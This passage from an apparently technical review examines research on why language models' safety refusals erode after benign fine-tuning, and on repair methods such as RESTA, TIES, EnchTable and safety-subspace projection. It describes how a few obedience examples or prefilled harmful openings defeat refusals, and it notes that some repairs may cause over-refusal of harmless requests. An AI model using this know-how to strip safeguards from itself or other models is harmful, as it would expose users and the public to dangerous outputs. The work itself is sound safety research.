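In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the original safety training. They hypothesized that refusals are less likely to survive fine-tuning when the safety data resemble the customer's data, because the model learns to refuse only within a narrow range of text, and fine-tuning on similar text disturbs what it learned.

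To test this, the researchers built chat models from base models so that they could control the safety data. They used either a full set of 7,774 harmful prompts paired with refusals or a subset of 1,000 or 5,000. Each subset contained the examples most similar to the customer's data, the least similar, or a random selection. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal representations of the texts. They then fine-tuned every model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries.

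The table gives the harmful-response rates for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Safety data | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
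| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The first row gives a baseline for a complete loss of safety training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a model with no safety training answered 55.3% of harmful requests. The model trained on 1,000 random safety examples was within about a point of that rate, so it had lost essentially all the benefit of its safety training. With all 7,774 examples, the rate rose from 3.3% to 32.3%, a little over half of the way to 55.3%.

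Hsiung and colleagues found that models stayed somewhat safer when their safety data was less similar to the benign fine-tuning data. They tested two Llama 2 models and two Gemma 2 models, each with two benign tasks and two sizes of safety subset. In all 16 comparisons, the model with the least similar safety data had a lower harmful-response rate than the one with the most similar, by an average of 6.6 points. This effect was small, since fine-tuning typically raised the rate by 30 points or more. The amount of safety data mattered more. On Alpaca, using all 7,774 safety examples instead of a random 1,000 lowered the final rate by 24 points.

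The paper reports a difference of up to 10.33 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning on SAMSum, with 5,000 safety examples (80.3% against 70.0%). Some of the gap existed before the customer's training began, when the models with the most and least similar data differed by 6.3 points on average. Fine-tuning most clearly created a gap in the smaller Gemma model, where the difference grew from 2 points to 20.

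Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Of three instruction datasets, Orca was the most similar to a set of safety data, but training on 15,000 Orca examples produced no harmful responses, and training on 50,000 produced 0.2%. They used a different measure of similarity, and all three similarity scores were so close to zero that they doubted similarity could explain the result. Orca's answers are detailed explanations written by GPT-4. They may already be close to what a chat model would write, so learning them may change the model less.

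### Predictions that separate conflict from its rivals

All three explanations can account for a loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning, so the loss alone doesn't favor any of them. They differ in which changes to the training should help preserve refusals.

| Explanation | Should protect refusals | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict | Removing whatever opposes safety from the customer's training | Gentler settings, if the model learns the task equally well |
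| Optimizer settings | Gentler settings on the same data | Replacing one benign dataset with another |
| Similarity | Safety data less like the customer's data | Gentler settings, if the model learns the task equally well |

Kim and colleagues' Dolly result contradicts the strict forms of both the conflict and similarity explanations, because gentler fine-tuning settings preserved refusals without reducing answer quality. But their Orca result is hard to explain by settings alone, since the choice of benign data made the difference between 18.5% and almost nothing.

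Their noise experiment is even harder to explain by conflict. They added random noise to the model's weights instead of fine-tuning it. At a certain noise level the refusals disappeared, while the quality of ordinary answers declined only slowly. Random noise has no task that could conflict with safety, and in a model with billions of weights it is nearly perpendicular to any particular gradient. Refusals can therefore fail just because the weights have moved.

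The best evidence for conflict comes from A-GEM, a method that Kim and colleagues included for comparison. At each step, A-GEM removes any part of the gradient on the customer's data that opposes the gradient on a stored set of safety examples, much as PCGrad does. This reduced harmful responses from 16.0% to 0.6% on Dolly and from 18.5% to 2.3% on Alpaca. Since A-GEM changes training only when the two gradients are opposed, they must have been opposed at some steps.

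However, A-GEM would also work if the tasks were compatible and the model was only forgetting. In the toy model of forgetting, safety requires a = 1 and the customer's task requires a + b = 3. The safety gradient is zero at first, so a rises slightly. This drift makes the safety gradient oppose the task gradient, so A-GEM blocks any further rise in a and lets only b increase. Training ends close to a = 1, b = 2, where both tasks succeed.

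A-GEM lowered answer quality from 4.46 to 3.81 on Dolly and from 4.98 to 4.16 on Alpaca, as would be expected if safety and the customer's task competed. But replaying safety examples cut harmful responses on Alpaca to 9.8% and left quality at 4.97, so at least some of A-GEM's quality loss may come from the method, or from pushing the harmful-response rate so low. A useful control would remove an equally large part of the customer's gradient in a random direction. If that protected refusals just as well, the benefit would come from smaller updates and not from removing the part of the gradient that conflicts with safety.

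## Why refusals can fail without opposing gradients

Kim and colleagues' noise experiment suggests that refusals may fail simply because they depend on something easily disturbed. Of two attempts in 2026 to identify it, one focuses on the shape of the loss around the safety-trained weights, and the other on the last step between recognizing a harmful request and declining it. Both use Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

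### Fisher information

In a simple example, a model has a single weight w and refuses a harmful request with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). With respect to w, the log-probability of refusing has slope 1 − p and the log-probability of complying has slope −p. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope over the model's own responses, which is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the same small change in w changes the refusal probability about 25 times as much when the model refuses half the time as when it refuses 99% of the time.

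With many weights, Fisher information is a matrix F. A small change Δ in the weights shifts the model's output probabilities by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. F defines a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, each with its own sharpness λ. Moving the weights a distance δ along one of these directions produces a KL divergence of about λδ²/2.

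If a few directions hold nearly all the sharpness, most changes to the weights should be harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random update to a model with n weights has, on average, only d/n of its squared length in any d chosen directions. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that fraction is one ten-millionth. Fine-tuning on arithmetic often affects refusals, even though this calculation suggests it shouldn't.

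### The curvature account

Springer and colleagues explain this with curvature. The task gradient turns as the weights move, so training that avoids the sensitive directions at first can bend into them later. They prove results for models that meet three conditions:

1. Sensitivity is concentrated. A small number of directions each have a sharpness of at least λ, and the sharpness of all the others adds up to almost nothing.
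2. The first step is nearly safe. The part of the task gradient that lies in the sensitive directions has a length of at most ε, a small number.
3. The path bends. As the model moves along the task gradient, that gradient changes, and the part of the change that lies in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sharpness, is at least γ.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Its task loss is −x − cxy, its safety loss is λy²/2, and training on the task starts at x = 0, y = 0. The task gradient is initially (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x and does not affect the safety loss. But the slope of the task loss in y is −cx, which becomes nonzero as soon as x grows. Under gradient flow, which idealizes training as infinitely small steps, x is about t after time t. y then grows at a rate of about ct, so it reaches about ct²/2, and the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8.

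With c = 0.1 and λ = 100, the safety loss is about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues' general result has the same form. Drift into the sensitive directions grows with the square of time, and the safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so the loss grows with the fourth power of time. They offer this as the reason refusals seem to collapse suddenly.

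In this account, the task and safety gradients don't oppose each other at the start of training, but they do later. Once y is above zero, the safety loss has a nonzero gradient, (0, λy), and its cosine with the task gradient is about −ct, or −0.1 at t = 1. As in the toy model of forgetting, the drift causes the opposition. A check before training would therefore find no conflict, but a method that checks at every step, such as A-GEM, would keep y close to zero.

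Springer and colleagues argue that methods which keep updates out of the sensitive directions give only temporary protection. The bending path alone doesn't show this, because deleting the y part of every update in the two-weight model keeps y at exactly zero forever. The argument holds only if the sensitive directions turn during training, so that a list of them made at the start goes out of date.

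### How far the proof reaches

The proof assumes that the starting model already gives exactly the responses its developers want, which makes the safety loss flat at the starting point. Released models don't meet this assumption. Llama 3.1, for example, answered 6.2% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. If the safety loss has an upward slope of only 0.01 along x, it rises by 0.001 by t = 0.1, which is 80 times the fourth-power term at that point. A negative cosine indicates this kind of upward slope along the path of the task. An appendix weakens the assumption but still requires the model to be at a minimum of the safety loss, where no small step in any direction improves safety.

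The result also holds only for times that are short, but not too short. The lower bound on drift is γt²/2 − εt, minus a term of order t³, so it cannot be positive until t exceeds 2ε/γ. The lower bound on the safety loss also subtracts a term of order t³, which is larger than the t⁴ term when t is small enough. Proving fourth-power growth therefore requires a range of t large enough for the t⁴ term to dominate and small enough for the approximations to hold, and the proof does not establish that such a range exists.

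This gap can change how much the safety loss grows. Suppose the safety loss in the two-weight model is λ(y − cx²/2)²/2. At the starting point it has the same sensitive direction and sharpness as before, so all three conditions hold with the same numbers. But the safest settings now lie along the curve y = cx²/2, which training follows at first. The fourth-power term therefore vanishes, and at t = 1 the safety loss is below one millionth instead of 0.125.

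Another appendix rules out cases like this by requiring the drift to outpace the turning of the sensitive directions. Whether a real model meets that requirement has to be measured. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, which overstates what they prove.

### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on seven datasets. Three were benign, one contained plainly harmful answers, and three, such as a set of bad medical advice, were chosen to cause damage without being openly harmful. A language model rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, the answers to 520 harmful requests. The researchers also estimated the Fisher information from 100 safe answers and confirmed that a few directions dominate it, as the first condition requires.

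They then computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each fine-tuned model, where Δ is the total change in the weights. After full fine-tuning, the score was mostly low for the benign datasets and high for the damaging ones. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked for their similarity to harmful data. Training on it raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap score was not clearly higher than those of the benign datasets.

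After LoRA training, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, so Fisher information measured before training predicts harmfulness poorly. Two of their LoRA runs caused no measurable damage. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or school arithmetic.

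The overlap score tests the claim that movement in sharp directions harms safety. It is calculated from the final weight change, so it doesn't show how the weights got there. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they say would be computationally prohibitive, and they did not track safety during training. None of their experiments tests the fourth-power law.

Other evidence on timing fits this explanation poorly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on two benign tasks and measured how often it gave harmful responses early and late in training.

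| Task | Before | After 10 updates | After more than 600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing dialogues | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |

The first 10 of 600 updates did most of the damage. If damage had grown with the fourth power of the number of updates over the whole run, they would have done less than one ten-millionth of it. The law is only meant to hold for short times, so it could still describe those ten updates, but then it would not describe the rest of training.

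The same paper reports a result that gradient flow cannot easily explain. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates instead of starting at the full rate, the harmful-response rate after training on dialogue summaries fell from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the summaries were just as good. In gradient flow, a lower learning rate only makes the model move more slowly along the same path, and lowering it for ten of 600 updates shortens the distance covered by about 1%. The size of the first steps evidently matters, but gradient flow ignores it by assuming that steps are infinitely small.

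### Sharpness near the output

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on low-conflict examples still removed most refusals, and they place the weak point near the model's output. They argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful, and that benign fine-tuning breaks the link between recognition and refusal while the model can still recognize harmful requests.

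They estimated Fisher information for refusals from 100 harmful requests, and for comparison from 100 SciQ science questions. In the baseline Llama 3.1 model, the sharpest directions accounted for 49.1% of the sharpness in the leading 64 directions for refusals and 27.1% for science questions. The gap was widest near the output, at 71.8% against 22.3% in one late layer. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' first condition, but part of the gap may arise because refusals resemble one another far more than answers to different science questions do, which probably makes their gradients more alike too.

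Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples then reduced the top sharpness for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned that model on 100 benign examples, the middle layers became even flatter, but sharpness in an output matrix of the last layer rose 11.2-fold. In a model trained on SciQ instead, the same fine-tuning raised sharpness for science questions in that matrix only 1.2-fold.

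These changes may be partly a by-product of how confidently the model refuses. Guo and colleagues' estimate uses only the gradient of the target refusal, so in the one-weight model it equals (1 − p)², not p(1 − p). If safety training raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, this measure falls 2,500-fold. The 100 test requests also came from the safety-training data, where the model should be most confident. A small drop in p, from 0.99 to about 0.967, is enough to raise the measure 11.2-fold, so the sharpening could result from weaker refusals instead of causing them. The location of the change is still informative, because lower confidence would not by itself explain why the middle layers grew flatter while the last one sharpened.

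### Reading and replacing internal states

Guo and colleagues also examined how the model processes a harmful request. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates an internal state, and the last state determines the next token. The researchers applied the model's output step to the state after every layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. They then compared the highest score among refusal words with the highest among compliant words.

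In the safety-trained model, the refusal score climbed through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the refusal score still climbed, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This is the most direct evidence that a refusal signal remains after fine-tuning. However, the scores are based on only a few chosen words and don't show whether the signal is specific to harmful requests.

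To test for causation, the researchers gave both models the same harmful request. At the point where the answer begins, they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state after a given layer with the safety-trained model's. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. Copying from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained one turned refusal into compliance.

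Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. The 96.9% figure is weak support for this because only a rescaling and the conversion into word scores follow the last layer, so a copied final state should carry over nearly the whole difference wherever in the network it arose. The results for earlier layers are more useful. Copies made there had less effect, which suggests that late computation in the fine-tuned model can still turn a safe state into a compliant answer. But each copy replaced the state at only one position in the text, so later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's states for the rest of the request.

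### The first few tokens

In an earlier paper, from 2024, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that chat models and their base models assigned to each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to the requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers call this concentration of differences in the first few tokens shallow safety alignment.

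The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose that before safety training, a model gives a compliant opening with probability 0.8 and then continues harmfully with probability 0.9, for a total of 0.72. Safety training that cuts the first probability to 0.001 without changing the second lowers the total to 0.0009. The model then looks safe, but anything that restores the opening also restores the harmful answer. Llama 2 behaved much like this. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and given 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time.

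A shallow change of this kind could be lost even when later tuning doesn't oppose safety training. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch made the gradients much larger on the first few tokens than on later ones, even for benign data. They hypothesize that these large updates to how answers begin also disturb the openings of refusals, which would explain why most of the damage came in the first ten updates and why warm-up prevented so much of it. The warm-up result is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

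The openings also weaken one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They made their fine-tuned models start each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Harmful responses fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. Since the phrase contains no knowledge about safety, they infer that the models must still have had that knowledge.

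Qi and colleagues tested refusal prefixes on base models, which have had no safety training. Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in the Gemma base model. Models learn from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology, so a refusal after such a prefix doesn't show that any effect of safety training remains.

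### Sharp directions or a flat region

Springer and colleagues locate safety in sharp directions, where small movements do great damage. Guo and colleagues find that safety training flattens the region around the model. Both can be true of the same model, because safety training could reduce the sharpness in every direction a hundredfold and still leave the same few directions much sharper than the others.

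The two accounts still make different predictions. In the two-weight model, the damage is λc²t⁴/8, so reducing λ a hundredfold should reduce the damage at any given time by the same factor. More safety training should then protect refusals well. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 extra safety examples helped somewhat, but 256 made Llama more fragile than it was with none. Either the extra training also strengthened the coupling c, which no one measured, or sharpness at the starting point poorly predicts the damage further away.

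The one-weight model gives a reason to suspect the second. At p = 0.99, the weight is about 4.6 and the Fisher information is only 0.0099. If the weight falls to zero, p drops to 0.5. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ estimates the KL divergence for that change at 0.10, but the true value is 0.64, about six times as much. When a model is confident, small weight changes barely affect its output, but fine-tuning that moves the weights far enough will change it substantially. Low Fisher information at the starting weights implies robustness only to small changes, so the loss of refusals after 100 examples doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' Fisher measurements.

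### What "overwritten" can mean

A few safety examples can restore refusals after fine-tuning weakens them. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 examples telling Llama 2 it was an absolutely obedient assistant cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and that 10 refusals then raised it to about 99%. Ten examples should not be enough to replace everything that safety training taught, so fine-tuning probably did not erase all of it.

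That inference holds only if refusing is hard to learn, and it may not be. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal, and in a separate run with one fixed sentence unrelated to safety. In each run, the model learned the response almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also gave it to harmful requests it had never seen. When refusals return quickly, the model could therefore be relearning them.

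The recovered refusal behavior could also be indiscriminate. The Arabic safety study found that models trained only on refusals can begin to refuse most benign requests within 10 steps, and Guo and colleagues' recovery settings give about ten updates for ten examples. They tested the recovered models on three benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, none of which measures over-refusal. Most scores hardly moved, but two of the eight recovered models lost 11 and 13 points on a yes-or-no reading test.

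Better evidence that some of the safety training survives later tuning comes from repairing models with a single example. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on benign tasks, then trained each one on a request about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal. They chose this example from 256 candidates. The table gives the harmful-response rates for the dialogue-summary task.

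| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

After training on the single example, each of the three models returned to a rate a little below its own starting point, and their order stayed the same even after fine-tuning on openly harmful answers. The example seems to have restored an earlier behavior rather than taught a new one, since learning blanket refusal would probably have brought all three rates near zero. Scores on the summary task hardly changed, and a Llama 2 model repaired the same way answered open-ended questions as well as it had before fine-tuning.

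The researchers use the geometry of the gradients to explain the repair. They report that the safety gradient has only a few important directions and that these are nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful data. Safety training and harmful data conflict over the right answer, but this doesn't imply that benign tasks oppose safety.

Whether later training erases what a model learned is easier to test with facts than with refusals. Zheng and colleagues taught a small model invented biographies, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they retrained the model from the end of the new training. One person's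 birthday cannot be worked out from another's, so the facts must still have been in the weights. This test would not work for refusals, because a model retrained to refuse some harmful requests could learn to give the same response to the others.

A temporary gradient conflict can make a model lose access to what it still knows. Zheng and colleagues found that the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions during those 150 steps. The tasks were still compatible, since both consisted of answering questions about different people, and mixing some old questions into the training restored the old skill.

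*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) describes how new training can hide old knowledge without erasing it. Training on new facts moved the model's internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the kind of answer that the new facts required. The old states kept their positions relative to one another, so the information that distinguished them was intact, but the model always gave the new kind of answer. In a small model, subtracting the shared shift eliminated this failure. Changes specific to each fact built up more slowly, and only these caused lasting loss.

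They did not test refusals, but their findings fit what Guo and colleagues saw inside the fine-tuned model, where the refusal score still rose but a general preference for compliance outweighed it. But access to the old facts sometimes returned as training on the new ones continued, whereas Llama's refusals had not returned after 5,000 benign examples.

Fine-tuning overwrites the model's tendency to open with a refusal, so a user who asks for something dangerous gets it, whatever the model still represents internally. But it probably doesn't overwrite everything safety training put into the weights, at least when the fine-tuning is short. A direct test would be to train a fine-tuned chat model and a model that never had safety training on the same few safety examples, then compare both harmful responses and over-refusal. If the two models improved equally fast, there would be little reason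 to think any of the original safety training had survived.

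## What task vectors show about interference between weight changes

The third claim in the hypothesis is that the total weight changes from safety training and other training interfere when combined in one model. Researchers can test this with very little extra training, because a weight change is a list of numbers that they can add to any model with the same layout.

### Adding weight changes

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the task vector, a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding a task vector to a model tends to improve its performance on the fine-tuning task, and subtracting it makes performance worse. Adding two task vectors to the model they both started from gives it both changes.

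In the ideal case described in *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model with several task vectors behaves as if it had only one task's vector on inputs from that task, and behaves like the starting model on unrelated inputs. Interference is any departure from this.

The simplest way for weight changes to interfere is by cancelling. The table shows invented changes to a model with three weights.

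| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Customer's task vector | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Plain sum | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| TIES merge | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The two changes to weight 2 have opposite signs, so the sum keeps only a quarter of the safety change and reverses the customer's. TIES merging, which Yadav and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to prevent such cancellation:

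1. Keep only the largest entries in each task vector (here, two of the three) and set the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and note the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have this sign, ignoring the rest, and add the scaled result to the starting model.

For weight 2 the total is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is positive, so TIES keeps the safety change of 0.8 and drops the customer's change of −0.6. If the customer's change had been −0.9, TIES would have kept it and dropped the safety change. TIES resolves each disagreement by the size of the changes, which may have little to do with how much either task depends on them.

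Opposite signs are weak evidence of interference, since two unrelated task vectors will have opposite signs on about half the weights. Changes with the same sign can also interfere. In the toy model of forgetting, safety requires a = 1 and the customer's task requires a + b = 3. If the model began at a = 0 and b = 0, the safety vector is (1, 0) and the customer's is (1, 1). Both raise a, and together they raise it to 2, above the value of 1 that safety requires.

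### RESTA

RESTA, an early method, repairs a fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of a safety vector, s, to its weights. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) assume that the weight change from fine-tuning has a useful part and an unwanted part, −λs. Adding γs changes the unwanted part to −(λ − γ)s, so only the useful part remains if γ equals λ.

Subtracting a base model from its chat version does not give a clean safety vector, because the difference also contains what the model learned about being helpful. The researchers instead trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to answer 100 harmful questions, then subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. They made one such vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and used γ = 0.5 throughout.

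The customer's five tasks were general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, school arithmetic, and code. Averaged over these tasks and three sets of harmful questions, RESTA cut the harmful-response rate from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA training and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The original chat model's rate was about 1.5%. The 5.1% result used DARE, a technique that sets a random 30% of the customer's weight changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Without DARE, the rate was 6.2%.

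The repair slightly lowered scores on the customer's tasks. The average relative drop was 2.4% after LoRA training and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. The largest drop was in coding after LoRA training, where the score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

If the two weight changes were strongly incompatible, restoring refusals should have reduced performance on the customer's task much more. RESTA is therefore good evidence against a strong form of the third claim, at least for these tasks and this model. It is weaker evidence for the method's assumption that fine-tuning had moved the model against the safety vector. For example, if refusals depend on the sum of two weights and the customer's training lowers one, a safety vector that raises the other will restore refusals even though the two changes are perpendicular. The task scores also do not measure over-refusal,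 which the added vector may have increased.

### When addition fails

Wu and colleagues tested RESTA, TIES and their own method, EnchTable, on three public models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each table cell gives the harmful-response rate, followed by the score on the model's specialty.

| Method | Code model | Mathematics model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.2% / 67.4% | 47.1% / 59.7% | 8.3% / 73.7% |
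| RESTA | 2.0% / 61.6% | 4.2% / 44.3% | 23.3% / 61.7% |
| TIES | 88.2% / 62.8% | 85.3% / 57.9% | 54.7% / 71.1% |
| EnchTable | 2.9% / 63.2% | 0.9% / 57.8% | 0.3% / 70.1% |

RESTA made the code and mathematics models much safer, but lowered the mathematics model's score by a quarter. It made the medical model both worse at medicine and less safe. The toy model shows how this can happen. Fine-tuning left it at a = 2 and b = 1, where a is already too high for safety. Adding half the safety vector raises a to 2.5, which increases the safety loss from 1 to 2.25 and the customer's loss from 0 to 0.25. It is unknown whether the medical model failed for this reason, but the result contradicts the idea that fine-tuning always subtracts some amount of one fixed safety vector.

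TIES made all three models less safe. If the customer's weight changes were larger than the safety changes, TIES would have kept the customer's changes in most places where the two conflicted. Its results also varied between model families. On a Mistral model, it cut the harmful-response rate from 64.8% to 9.4% but lowered the coding score from 40.6% to 33.3%. On a Qwen coding model, it reduced the coding score to zero.

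EnchTable also starts by training a safe model on harmful answers and subtracting, but it changes how researchers make and add the safety vector:

1. During the harmful training, replace the model with a linear approximation around its starting weights. In a linear model the effects of separate weight changes simply add up, so the resulting vector should combine more cleanly with others.
2. Rescale the safety vector to a fixed fraction β of the length of the customer's task vector. The default is β = 0.1.
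3. In each layer, compute an interference score s that grows as the main directions of the two vectors overlap, and multiply the safety vector by e⁻ˢ. A layer with a score of 0 gets the full change, and one with a score of 1 gets 37% of it.

The version in the table changes only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. A version that changes the middle feed-forward layers did slightly better, with rates of 1.9%, 0.6% and 0.2% and almost no loss on mathematics or medicine.

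The ablation suggests that the third step, which would have been the most relevant to interference, did not cause the improvement. Without steps 2 and 3, the repair left the code model's coding score unchanged, and the model still answered 80.6% of harmful requests. The safety vector was evidently too short to have any effect. Step 3 can only shorten it, so the benefit must have come from step 2, which lengthened it. RESTA may have failed on the Mistral model for the same reason, since it left the coding score unchanged and the harmful-response rate at 64.5%.

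A vector can also be too long. As Wu and colleagues raised β, the code model became safer up to about β = 0.12 and then less safe, while its coding score fell throughout. How they made the vector also mattered. When they used ordinary training in step 1, the repaired model answered 63.7% of harmful requests and scored only 57.7% on coding. Interference therefore depends heavily on which safety vector is added and how much of it, and a bad result from one method does not show that safety and the customer's task are incompatible. However, none of the study's eleven datasets tests over-refusal, so some of EnchTable's success may have come from making models refuse harmless requests too.

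### Looking for directions that belong to safety

Some methods assume that safety occupies its own set of directions in weight space, which would let a developer remove only the harmful part of a customer's weight change. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5.

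The researchers looked for safety directions in two kinds of weight change: the difference between each chat model and its base model, and the change produced by training the base model only on safe answers from BeaverTails. They split each change with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the change they account for. They treated the leading directions as candidates for a safety subspace, a set of directions that together encode safety.

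In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. They then projected the new weight changes onto the candidate directions and added only the projected part back to the chat model. As controls, they used the same number of directions drawn at random from the same decomposition, and directions from a random matrix.

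Harmful training did not move the weights along the candidate directions more than mathematics training did, as it should have if those directions were specific to safety. For both kinds of training, the squared length of the weight change that remained after projection was proportional to the number of directions kept, whether these were leading or random.

The top directions still had more effect on behavior. The table compares the top half of the directions with a random half. Harmfulness is an average rating from 1 to 5.

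| Chat model | Mathematics, leading | Mathematics, random | Harmfulness, leading | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 55% | 53% | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65% | 64% | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 74% | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25% | 23% | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 25% | 2.61 | 2.09 |

Weight changes along the leading directions made every model better at mathematics after mathematics training and more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect general learning and that any training has a large effect along them.

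The paper describes the two effects as equal, which the data do not establish. In Llama 2, the leading directions added one point to the mathematics score, a tenth of the total gain from fine-tuning, and 0.52 to harmfulness, almost a third of the total rise. Averaged over the five models, the advantage of the leading directions was about 14% of the full effect for mathematics and 22% for harmfulness. The mathematics differences are so small that rounding affects them, but the leading directions may be somewhat more important for safety than for mathematics without being specific to safety.

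The second experiment is closer to how a developer would use a safety subspace. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the candidate directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together as they removed more directions, whereas a useful filter would reduce harmfulness faster. Removing the leading directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random ones but reduced mathematical ability more, so the supposed safety directions made a worse filter than random directions.

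In the two Qwen models the researchers checked, general knowledge scores stayed within about a point under every projection, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so the results don't simply reflect broken or overcautious models. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from mathematics either, and the results were similar for a Llama model trained for safety with DPO.

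### Measuring overlap

Safety might still have its own directions somewhere outside the candidates. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight changes from alignment, harmful training and mathematics training in pairs. For each change, they took the smallest set of leading directions that held a given share of its squared length. Their overlap measure is

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m),

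where the columns of Q and R are the two sets of directions, k and m are the numbers of directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Perpendicular sets score 0 and identical sets score 1. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions would score about 0.1.

If a safety subspace exists, the weight changes from alignment and harmful training should overlap heavily, because both affect safety, though in opposite directions. All pairs of weight changes overlapped more than expected by chance, but alignment and harmful training were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The closest pair was harmful training and mathematics training in the chat models, and safety training and mathematics training in the models trained only on safe answers.

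The chat-model result may partly reflect how the researchers produced the weight changes. The harmful and mathematics training runs started from the same chat model and used the same settings, while the developer's alignment training started from the base model and was probably much longer. Two short runs from the same starting point could change the weights in similar directions for reasons unrelated to their training data.

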